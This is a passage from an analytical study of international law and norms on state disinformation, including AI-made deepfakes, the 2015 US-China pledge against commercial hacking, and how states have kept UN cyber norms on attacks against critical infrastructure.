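In a statement of October 2020, reposted by the blog barnoldlaw (2020), international lawyers treated the systems that give voters procedural information as part of the electoral process, alongside ballots and the reporting of results. This partly answers a defence the sponsor's lawyer could raise, that the polling stations opened on time and nobody tampered with the count. Scale would still matter, because an operation that reached only fifty people before the commission denied the fake would probably not meet Germany's test.

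The smear changes what voters believe about a candidate but leaves them free to vote for anyone. Lawful campaigning does the same, so the smear is legal on the narrow reading of coercion. On Dias's reading it could be a breach, since she gives lies about another country's politicians as a possible example. Her supporters can argue that people who vote on invented facts have not really chosen, and that hiding the sponsor stops them from discounting the source. But open propaganda also contains lies. If deception alone were coercion, much ordinary foreign broadcasting would be illegal, and states have not treated it that way.

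This legal line is awkward for anyone who wants a norm, because most known AI operations, including those of Storm-1516, Matryoshka and Dark Clark, resemble the smear more than the false date.

Spreading the false date might breach a state's sovereignty even without proof of coercion. According to Dias, most states that have taken a position hold that interfering with another state's inherently governmental functions, such as running elections, breaks international law. Britain disagrees, and regards sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, not a separate rule that a state can breach.

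The classification matters because a state injured by an unlawful act may take countermeasures. Dias thinks the injured state could disable the computers behind the operation if it first complained to the offending government and respected free expression. She does not think it could respond with unlawful information operations of its own. The former officials and others whom Byman and colleagues interviewed were less strict, and largely accepted deepfakes as retaliation for deepfakes.

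Nobody has tested much of this. Benincasa wrote in September 2023 that states had never directly alleged a violation of international law over a disinformation operation. In 2024, Lipovský notes, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of foreign interference, but that ruling concerned the election's validity and was not a legal claim against another state.

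### War propaganda and false news

Some content is unlawful however a state delivers it. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on civil liberties, requires governments to ban propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. To protect free speech at home, the United States, Britain, France and several other parties entered reservations about passing such laws. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Dias argues that the core duties behind the article bind every state anyway, as customary law.

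The ban on war propaganda is well established but narrow. It would apply to a fake atrocity video made to justify an invasion, such as the staged attack that the United States accused Russia of planning to film in February 2022. It would not apply to the fake of Vladimir Putin that Byman and colleagues imagined, because that fake was meant to turn Russians against a war.

The closest thing to a treaty on deceiving foreign audiences is a 1936 convention on broadcasting. Its parties agreed to stop transmissions from their territory that incite war or civil strife in another country. They also agreed to stop false statements likely to harm "good international understanding", if the broadcaster knew or should have known they were false. These rules cover a government's own stations. Dias counted 29 remaining parties in 2023, and the United States never joined. She argues that the convention reflects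 a more general duty that now extends to the internet, but a government accused under it would certainly object that its text is about broadcasting.

### Rights across borders

Human rights law protects false speech as well as true, so a government cannot ban every foreign lie that its citizens want to read or repeat. But the right to free expression belongs to people and private bodies, and intelligence services cannot claim it. Dias concludes that states must not spread false information and must protect the rights it endangers, including the rights to life and health. The Pentagon's campaign against China's Covid vaccine would be an obvious example of a state spreading such information.

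But the Filipinos who saw that campaign would have trouble relying on the law, because a state generally owes these duties only to people within its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, asks whether a state controls someone's enjoyment of a right, and a state could do that from abroad. According to Dias, the European Court of Human Rights has required physical control over the person, which rules out nearly everything that happens online. The United States has long argued that the covenant does not apply outside its territory.

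### Ruse and perfidy

The laws of war permit a good deal of lying. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, allows ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying their trust that the laws of war protect them or oblige them to protect someone else. The standard example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to accept it. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the older Hague rules, which bind it, also forbid treacherous killing and allow ruses.

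In March 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president telling his country to surrender to Russia. It was probably a lawful ruse against soldiers, because it relied on their obedience to their own commander rather than their trust in a legal protection. Killing soldiers who laid down their arms in response would have been a war crime under a different rule. An army that faked a Red Cross official promising safe passage to the wounded, and then ambushed them, would be committing perfidy.

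This rule protects combatants' trust in the law but does little for civilians who believe a lie. Other rules give civilians somewhat more protection. Dias notes that warring parties may not use information operations to terrorise civilians or to disrupt medical and humanitarian staff. She adds that they must take precautions to spare civilians from the effects of military operations, which she takes to include information operations. This duty might well cover the network that urged Iranians to go to Evin prison while Israel was bombing it. But these rules mostly apply during armed conflict, and most influence operations take place in peacetime.

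### What the UN experts wrote

The most widely accepted wording comes from the last UN expert group, whose members came from 25 states, including all three leading ones. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), the group expressed concern that governments were increasingly running "covert information campaigns" against one another online, and called this use of ICTs "malicious". It warned that such campaigns undermine trust, could escalate and "can threaten international peace and security".

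The experts discussed covert campaigns in their chapter on threats and left the eleven norms unchanged. Norm (a) could still be read to cover these campaigns, because the experts' guidance on it encourages states to refrain from using ICTs for activities that can threaten the maintenance of international peace and security, and they had described covert campaigns in nearly the same terms. However, they did not draw that conclusion themselves. The word "malicious" also lets any government exempt its own campaigns by calling them defensive.

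Working groups open to all UN members have since repeated the language. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which states adopted by consensus that July, adds countries in transition or emerging from armed conflict to the list of targets. It also mentions deepfakes as one way AI has made malicious activity easier.

In the same report, states reaffirmed that norms are not meant to prohibit action that international law otherwise allows. Most deception of foreign publics is lawful, so if states took this sentence literally, no voluntary norm of this kind could forbid a smear. States left proposals for new norms to the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that succeeded the working group.

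### Votes on propaganda and disinformation

In 1947 the UN General Assembly unanimously condemned propaganda likely to provoke a threat to peace, and in 1970 it declared by consensus that states must refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression. Agreement broke down when the texts went beyond war. In December 1981 the Assembly declared in resolution 36/103 that states have a duty to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in other states' affairs. The vote was 120 to 22, with the United States and most of its Western allies against.

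They had reason to object, because the same declaration gave states a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news" that could count as interference, and a duty not to exploit or distort human rights issues to put pressure on others. A government that tortured prisoners could have cited both passages against foreign critics. Supporting the resolution also committed a government to little in practice. The Soviet Union voted for it, and a few years later Soviet media were spreading the story that American scientists had created AIDS.

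The vote also weakens Dias's account of non-intervention, because several of her examples of unlawful propaganda come from this declaration, which most Western governments rejected at the time. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. They can be evidence of customary law when they have broad support, but a large group of states opposed this one.

The UN Human Rights Council came closer to a usable norm in 2022, when it adopted a resolution asking states to "refrain from conducting or sponsoring disinformation campaigns", at home or abroad (Power Law Africa, *UN Human Rights Council passes resolution on disinformation*, 2022). China called disinformation a common enemy but dissociated itself from the text, complaining that it paid too little attention to root causes. Venezuela declined to approve the resolution and alleged that some of its sponsors were behind disinformation campaigns themselves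 (UN News, *UN's rights council adopts 'fake news' resolution*, 2022).

The Council renewed the appeal by consensus on 6 July 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026). Forty governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, sponsored the draft, *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). The United States, Russia and China were not listed as sponsors. Consensus means only that no member called for a vote, and neither the United States nor Russia was a member of the Council that summer.

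Unlike the UN cyber reports, this resolution is plainly about what governments do themselves, but it isn't binding. It also concerns disinformation, so a state could argue that it doesn't cover invented personas who post true statements or sincere opinions.

### Dias's three categories

Dias wrote her study to advise the EU, its members and Canada on what norms against foreign manipulation should contain. She proposed sorting operations by how international law treats them.

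The first category covers campaigns that are lawful but harmful. It can include bot farms that wear down open debate, and would probably include Dark Clark's think tank, which published honest research by people who did not know who was running it. States would try to prevent, stop or remedy such campaigns when they cause significant harm in another country, through measures such as platform regulation, public education and sharing information about threats. Dias would require any limits on private speech to meet the usual human rights tests of a clear law, a legitimate aim and the least restrictive means.

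The second group covers operations that may be unlawful depending on who runs them, whom they target and how severe the effects are. States would promise not to use manipulation that undermines another state's governmental functions, coerces that state, breaches human rights or violates the laws of war. The false voting date belongs in this group.

The third is clearly unlawful and consists of war propaganda, propaganda that advocates civil strife in another state, incitement to discrimination or violence on grounds of nationality, race or religion, and incitement to genocide or other international crimes. Dias describes these as off-limits for everyone and suggests that negotiators start with what they can most easily agree on.

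Her categories are useful, but they expose a difficulty with her plan. Agreement is easiest on the third category, which existing law already covers but which includes few of the known AI operations. The first category probably includes most of them, but there her draft mainly deals with defending against others' campaigns, and she does not plainly ask governments to give up their own.

### Pledges about AI

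China has made the broadest statement by any leading state about AI and foreign publics. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), "We oppose using AI technologies for the purposes of manipulating public opinion". It also opposed using AI to spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. China issued the text alone and later circulated it at the UN. The wording makes no exception for Chinese operations, but "we oppose" is a weaker commitment than "we will not".

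In RAND's *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), the policy researcher Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga called China's statement a lie, citing a Microsoft report that China-affiliated actors had been trying out AI images since at least March 2023. He wanted President Biden to propose that both countries renounce using AI to manipulate each other's populations. He did not expect Beijing to comply, but Washington could have cited a signed pledge afterwards. Biden and Xi Jinping met that week and agreed to start talks on AI risks, but made no such pledge. OpenAI has since caught operators who were probably in China using its models for covert campaigns, though it has not shown that the government ordered them.

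Other AI agreements mostly regulate companies or leave out the agencies that would run such operations.

| Text | Who accepted it | Effect on a state's own deception abroad |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers (2023) | The seven G7 governments | None directly; it asks companies to make AI content identifiable |
| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | The United States and more than fifty others, but not Russia or China | Requires legal compliance, testing and oversight, with no specific limit on influence operations |
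| General Assembly resolution on trustworthy AI (2024) | All UN members, without a vote | Excludes military uses |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security activities |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law in the EU | Bans some manipulative AI and requires labels on deepfakes, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
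| China's rules on generative AI services (2023) | Binding law in China | Cover services offered to the public in mainland China |

The European texts exempt national security, so an EU member's intelligence service can make a deepfake for a foreign audience without breaking the AI Act, while a company in the EU that publishes one generally has to disclose it. The legislators probably did not have deepfakes in mind, since states routinely keep national security out of treaties and regulations. But anyone who wants a norm on AI deception would have to persuade governments to depart from that practice.

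### How far a norm has come

In Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, a general norm against state disinformation is still emerging, with promoters and a written text. Its forty sponsors are about a fifth of the UN's members, well short of the third at which a norm tends to start spreading on its own, and they include none of the leading states. A norm specifically about AI deception is less developed, since China's statement is closer to what Finnemore calls a principle than to a rule about who must do what.

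A few narrower rules, such as the bans on perfidy and on propaganda for aggressive war, are much older and firmer. States broadly accept these bans, even when they break them. Opinion also seems to be moving towards treating false voting instructions as unlawful, although no government appears to have brought a case over them.

What governments say when caught suggests that they don't yet feel bound by any wider rule. After Reuters exposed the vaccine campaign, a Pentagon spokeswoman pointed to China's own disinformation about the United States. She did not deny the operation or claim that a rule allowed an exception for it. Russia's Chernukhin has conceded that no international law yet covers deepfakes.

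McKeown's idea of norm regress, in which a leading state undoes a norm that others have long accepted, therefore applies only to the narrow rules. For smears, fake personas and most of what the American military has asked for, the relevant question is Mazanec's, whether a norm can form at all. A leading state that deceives foreign publics in these ways disregards a request from the Human Rights Council and helps decide whether states will ever expect one another to honor it.

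## The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither of their governments would hack companies to help its own businesses. This is the only case in which two leading states agreed on a rule about hacking and one of them then seemed to change its conduct. It is the best example for people who think written norms can restrain leading states, since a government may have given up something useful because it had promised to. The example looks weaker now than it did a year after the summit.

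### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

The United States accepted that every state hacks for national security but held that no state should hack private companies for commercial gain, as Segal and Laskai explain in *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations. Under this rule, American spies could break into a Chinese telecoms company to learn about the Chinese army, but Chinese soldiers could not steal an American steelmaker's files and give them to its Chinese competitor.

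In June 2015, Washington disclosed that federal personnel records had been stolen. The rule allowed even this theft. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, classed it as spying for a state's own use, according to *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017).

The distinction suited the United States, whose companies owned much of the technology worth stealing. Critics of the American position pointed out that few other countries would recognise it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). Security and commerce are also harder to separate in China, where the state owns many of the largest companies.

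Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made the American position look worse by showing that US agencies also spied on foreign companies, including Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. Beijing argued that Washington was hypocritical to complain. In May 2014 an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance" (quoted in *Redline Drawn*, a 2016 report by the American security company FireEye). Washington replied that its agencies did not pass what they found to American firms. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the US government evidently believed it was asking China to follow a rule it already followed.

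### Pressure before the summit

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report tracing years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, in a guarded building in Shanghai. The evidence included the hackers' logins to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts over the army's own network, which is outside China's internet censorship. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusations irresponsible.

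Exposure by itself had only a brief effect. In slides from a year after the Mandiant report, FireEye (2014) reported that all the suspected Chinese groups had reacted to it together, then returned to their normal level of activity with the same targets and methods. Snowden's disclosures, which began within months of the Mandiant report, also drew attention away from China.

The US government then turned to penalties. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. Many in Washington doubted that the charges would achieve anything, since China was not going to hand over the officers. That August the department charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen data on American military aircraft, and he later pleaded guilty. His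 case fits poorly with the American distinction between commercial and national security spying, because a state would want plans for a rival's fighter jets for its security.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By late August newspapers reported that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September, about a week before Xi was due in Washington, Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Segal and Laskai say that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

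### The promise and its spread

The presidents announced the agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), each government agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property with the aim of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same English wording the next day in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so neither side could later claim to have agreed to something else.

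The qualifiers leave a lot of room for denial. A government can say that it did not know about a hacker, or that it wanted a stolen design for its armed forces. A navigation program, for example, is useful to both a navy and a shipping company. At the news conference, Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he understood.

The two governments also agreed to help with each other's investigations, set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year, and they welcomed that summer's UN report on cyber norms. The text provides for no inspections or penalties, but Obama said he would keep using sanctions where he had proof. He told reporters that the question was "are words followed by actions?" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

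In under two years, a rule the United States wanted became a written commitment by most of the world's largest economies, including China, the country it was aimed at. China made a similar deal with Britain a month after the US-China agreement. In November the G20 leaders, including Russia's, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft, dropping the word "knowingly" from the US-China text. Poplin (2015), in *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué*, notes that the new wording still leaves room for intelligence work. Obama said the norms had been "drafted by the United States", according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. Australia and Canada later reached their own agreements with Beijing.

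### What FireEye counted

Most claims that China's conduct changed go back to the FireEye report of June 2016. The company reviewed activity from early 2013 to the spring of 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. It drew on its own investigations, its monitoring service and data from its detection products, and counted a compromise whenever hackers got into a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, 182 on the networks of US organisations and 80 in 25 other countries or territories.

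FireEye published the monthly figures as a chart, and people have interpreted it differently. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua 2017), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, estimates the values by eye. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith 2016) gives the interpretation of a Harvard law professor who had been sceptical of the agreement.

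| Account | Earlier monthly level | Later monthly level |
|---|---|---|
| Segal and Laskai | 60 in February 2013 | Under 10 by May 2016 |
| MIT Technology Review | Peak of just over 70 in September 2013 | 10 by the start of September 2015 |
| Goldsmith | 60 to 70 in 2014 | Under 10 from autumn 2015 |
| Chua | 35 in December 2014 | 10 in September 2015, 3 in May 2016 |

The accounts are compatible if the level stayed high and uneven from early 2013 until about mid-2014, when FireEye says the decline began. They differ mainly in their starting month. Every account that covers the period puts the level at about ten by the time of the summit. If the level fell from 60 to 10 before Obama and Xi announced the agreement and from 10 to 3 afterwards, nearly nine-tenths of the decline came before the announcement.

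The chart shows active compromises, not new break-ins. The total of 262 compromises over forty months averages fewer than seven a month, so for the line to reach 60, the chart must include long intrusions in every month they lasted. The line would fall if victims removed hackers sooner, even if hackers broke in just as often. Companies also tend to discover intrusions late, so the last few months on the chart probably omit some that nobody had found by June 2016.

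These problems cast more doubt on how far Chinese hacking fell than on whether it fell. Symantec, another security company, reported a marked decline in 2017. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, had reported continuing Chinese intrusions in October 2015 but later agreed that they had fallen. The director of the National Security Agency testified in April 2016 that Chinese hacking was down. In August 2016 FireEye, whose business depends on companies' fear of hackers, announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity.

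### Why the hacking fell

The agreement cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. Chua argues that it made the decline faster and steadier. By his estimates, active compromises fell by 57 per cent (from 35 to 15) between December 2014 and August 2015, and by 70 per cent (from 10 to 3) between September 2015 and May 2016. These counts are so small that a few undiscovered intrusions would erase the difference between the two percentages. Smaller counts would also be expected to vary less from month to month.

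American pressure before the agreement is a more likely cause of the decline, which began shortly after the indictments of May 2014. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, when the threat of sanctions was greatest. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

The timing also fits Xi's own reforms. He had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, and some hackers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) seem to have been working for companies on the side. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned enterprise had hired Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption. Giving up commercial hacking did the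 country little harm, he said, though it was "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". The formal reorganisation of the army's hackers is a weaker explanation, because Xi created their new command only at the end of 2015.

Goldsmith combines the two explanations. Xi may have learned from American exposure what his subordinates were doing, which helped him bring them under control. On this account, the indictments worked by informing Xi rather than frightening him. The sanctions Washington had threatened were, in Goldsmith's view, not very costly anyway.

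The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned to move espionage from easily detected army units to the more skilled Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. If so, China never meant to give up commercial theft and "just intended to stop getting caught". Porter, who was FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, accepts that the company could have missed some intrusions. But FireEye's customers included over half of the 500 largest American companies, and he thinks some security firm or victim would almost certainly have noticed if theft had continued on the old scale.

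Some Chinese hacking shifted to other targets. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites a report by the Russian security firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Porter saw more Chinese operations against political and military targets in Asia. The promise did not cover spying of that kind. FireEye also recorded a decline in Chinese hacking outside the United States, but it can count only the hacking it detects on its customers' networks, and it probably had few customers in Russia.

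Even the intrusions that FireEye did see are hard to classify. From late 2015 to mid-2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, but FireEye did not observe them stealing anything. Another group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company. None of this proves that the agreement was broken, because that depends on what a government meant to do with the data.

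Easily detected theft from American companies almost certainly fell for reasons that were mostly in place before the summit. The agreement may have helped keep it low for a year or two. Porter reports an internal FireEye study which found that Chinese targeting of Western genetic research dropped sharply after September 2015, though Beijing still wanted the technology. That is the best evidence that the promise itself led China to give up something it wanted.

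### The return

In November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three Chinese nationals who worked for the security firm Boyusec. It accused them of hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning equipment, for commercial advantage. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's office concluded that China was continuing a practice of commercial hacking that went back more than ten years, according to Asia Times. In a memorandum of 22 March (Federal Register, 2018), President Trump repeated the finding and ordered action on tariffs.

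A report that helps to justify tariffs is not a neutral source, and for a while US agencies differed in what they said about China's compliance. That July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement". By then, security companies including FireEye were reporting new attacks on American firms. China denied any role.

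Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the hacking's return. One is that Beijing never intended to stop, and the new hackers had finished setting up. The other is that Chinese officials saw little point in keeping the promise once Washington was restricting Chinese investment, shutting out Chinese telecoms companies and imposing tariffs. The trade war cannot fully explain the return, because the Boyusec hacking took place before the tariffs.

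The official American view then hardened. In May 2024 the Trade Representative's office, USTR, found that China had "persisted and even become more aggressive" in trying to acquire foreign technology, particularly through hacking and cybertheft. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve more Chinese nationals, including employees of a hacking contractor, i-Soon, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which had been the Americans' main partner in the talks that followed the 2015 agreement. Prosecutors said the hackers acted partly on government orders and partly on their own initiative. Many of the alleged victims were government agencies and critics of Beijing, so the case bears less on trade secrets than on the agreement's word "knowingly", which rules out little when a state buys from freelancers. It is unclear whether, in 2026, either government still considered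 itself bound by the promise.

### What made a bargain possible

The agreement covered only hacking to steal intellectual property for companies' commercial advantage. Each side could go on hacking the other's government, since neither would have agreed to give up espionage. But violations were hard to prove because the agreement depended on the purpose of the hacking, which is difficult to establish.

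The United States also believed that it already followed the rule it proposed, which it could not have said of a rule against deceiving foreign publics. It therefore gave up nothing and could tell China that it was asking for equal treatment. Xi probably gave up little as well, if the hacking mostly benefited army units and companies that he wanted to discipline.

Private companies could roughly check whether China was complying. Governments are reluctant to publish intelligence, but security firms sell it, and hackers who reuse tools against many victims leave patterns that a firm with enough customers can recognise. Porter argues that public counts of intrusions also helped politically, because without them a few ambiguous cases could have dominated the American debate and discredited the agreement. But the best-known counts came from American firms and measured only Chinese conduct, so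 nobody checked American compliance in the same way.

Finally, Beijing had reason to believe that Washington would impose a penalty, at a moment when Xi wanted a successful visit. Such a threat works only if the other side expects to avoid the penalty by complying. By 2018 Washington had already imposed tariffs and restrictions on China for many reasons besides hacking. Stopping the theft would not by itself have removed them, so the threat had lost much of its force.

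### What the rival camps can claim

The case fits Mazanec's theory that a young norm lasts only while powerful states think it serves their interests. China accepted the rule when it required little of it and sanctions were close. According to the US, China broke the rule when relations soured.

The 2015 agreement does not show that a norm can form while its main promoter is violating it, because the spying that Snowden exposed did not break the rule that Washington was proposing. Those who think norms can survive bad conduct can still point out that the charge of hypocrisy did not prevent agreement. Two years after Snowden, China accepted the distinction it had mocked. It has also never claimed a right to steal trade secrets, and its denials leave the rule formally unchallenged.

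Fischerkeller and Harknett, who want the United States to compete and let limits emerge from conduct, cite the 2015 promise as a failure of negotiated text. Over ten years, they are right. But the decline in theft followed indictments and threatened sanctions, not military hacking, and Fischerkeller later dismissed penalties of that kind as ineffective. Cyber Command adopted their approach in 2018, and six years later American officials found the theft worse. The theft might have been worse still without the approach, so this does not refute it, but its advocates cannot claim the case as a success.

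The agreement partly supports advocates of going first, since Washington could hardly have demanded that China stop stealing for its companies if American agencies had openly done the same. But by its own account the United States had refrained from such theft for years, and its example alone did not persuade Beijing, which agreed only after Washington threatened sanctions.

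## Critical infrastructure and the other UN cyber norms after 2015

The promise on commercial hacking was a bargain between two governments, and Washington had a penalty ready. The eleven UN norms of the same year had much wider support but no penalty, and states have now had eleven years to keep or break them. All eleven have the same endorsement and legal form, so neither can explain any differences in how well states have kept them.

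### Attacks on power supplies

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies, switched off about thirty substations and cut power to some 225,000 customers for several hours. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly traced to hacking. A year later the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

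Outsiders are unlikely ever to see a clearer breach of norm (f), which covers critical infrastructure. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but its partners were slower, and for years Russia faced almost no consequences. The US Justice Department charged nobody until October 2020, when it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers.

In June 2017 the same unit hid a destructive program, which researchers named NotPetya, in updates to Ukrainian tax software. It wiped computers in Ukrainian ministries and banks, then spread by itself around the world, crippling the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It also reached Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia in February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions a month later, and the EU did so in 2020. Russia denied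 responsibility and continued its attacks. An hour before the invasion of February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries, and in December 2023 they shut down Ukraine's largest mobile operator.

Governments now react faster. In late December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy system and failed. Britain, which blamed Russian intelligence, said the attack could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript of the July 2026 talks. On 13 July, less than seven months after the attack, the EU and Britain announced their first joint cyber sanctions, against Russian intelligence officers and the criminals and contractors working with them. Compliance has not improved in the same way.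 Ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, Western governments were accusing Russia of the same kind of attack on a NATO member.

### Access without damage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that began breaking into infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. Its targets include utilities, transport, communications and ports. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. This is called pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access now in order to cause disruption later. The most likely occasion for such disruption would be a war over Taiwan.

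In January 2024 US officials announced that the FBI had removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of hijacked routers, which the group had used to hide its traffic. The group then built another network of hijacked devices. It replaces the devices quickly and has used them to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. The victims include utilities and US Energy Department facilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. The operators of the Trickbot botnet had responded to American disruption in much the same way. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, September 2026) concluded that the United States lacked both the defences and the credible deterrent needed to meet the Chinese threat.

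At the UN on 17 February 2025, the American delegate condemned China's "wide-scale pre-positioning" in infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere, and said Beijing meant to use the threat of harm to civilians to deter Washington and cause panic. China claimed a right of reply. According to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, its delegate asked the United States to promise the world that it had "never launched any pre-positioning" itself.

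Washington would have found that promise hard to make. In 2016 The New York Times reported that American planners had prepared to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed. In 2019 it reported that Cyber Command had placed disruptive code inside Russia's grid, a report President Trump called untrue. Neither report included proof that outsiders could check, but the Chinese delegate could make the question awkward without it.

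The question implied that pre-positioning is discreditable, which supported a norm a little, as Cuba's complaints about American torture did. But the delegate was trying to silence a complaint and did not offer to stop anything. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted to American officials, at a private meeting the previous December, that the intrusions were a response to US support for Taiwan. If that is right, Beijing regards its access as a deterrent and is unlikely to give it up for a voluntary norm.

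Norm (f) also leaves accused states a defense, because hidden access does no damage until someone uses it. The United States can reply that a water utility holds few secrets, so an intruder who stays there for years must intend sabotage. The UN has never settled this point. States could have written a rule on pre-positioning at any time since 2015, and may not have done so because several of them would be breaking it.

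### American operations in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise" that the United States has, and former officials saw signs of a military hacking operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that US officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted radars.

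The evidence of physical attack is stronger. Videos show bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and engineers who watched them told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages (*The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, 2026). A Venezuelan systems engineer said the affected areas stayed dark for a couple of hours, which fits gunfire better than a reversible hack. Cyber Command has not confirmed that it touched the grid, and outsiders do not know whether its general role was reconnaissance, disruption or both, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. The hacking of the grid therefore remains an allegation, though one that American officials have encouraged. If it happened, the hackers must have studied the system from inside beforehand, and Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, thought that finding the targets had probably taken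 months. Washington would also have done in Caracas what it had condemned at the UN eleven months earlier.

There is less doubt about Iran. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that Cyber Command was among the "first movers" in the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 and had disrupted Iranian communications, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. The Record also reported that the command had supported the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An alleged Israeli hack sent warnings through a prayer-calendar app with millions of downloads, according to Lawfare, so the opening of the war combined hacking with an influence operation. In July Iran told the UN that it had faced more than 100 cyberattacks a day, on targets including banks, fuel distribution and telecoms, though outsiders cannot check the figure.

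The qualifier about legal obligations in norm (f) gives the attackers a partial defence, since the laws of war allow attacks on infrastructure that serves a military purpose. Israel's delegate made this kind of defence in July, describing its operations as lawful acts in a continuing armed conflict. Under the reasoning of the Nicaragua judgment, defending the operations this way confirms the rule.

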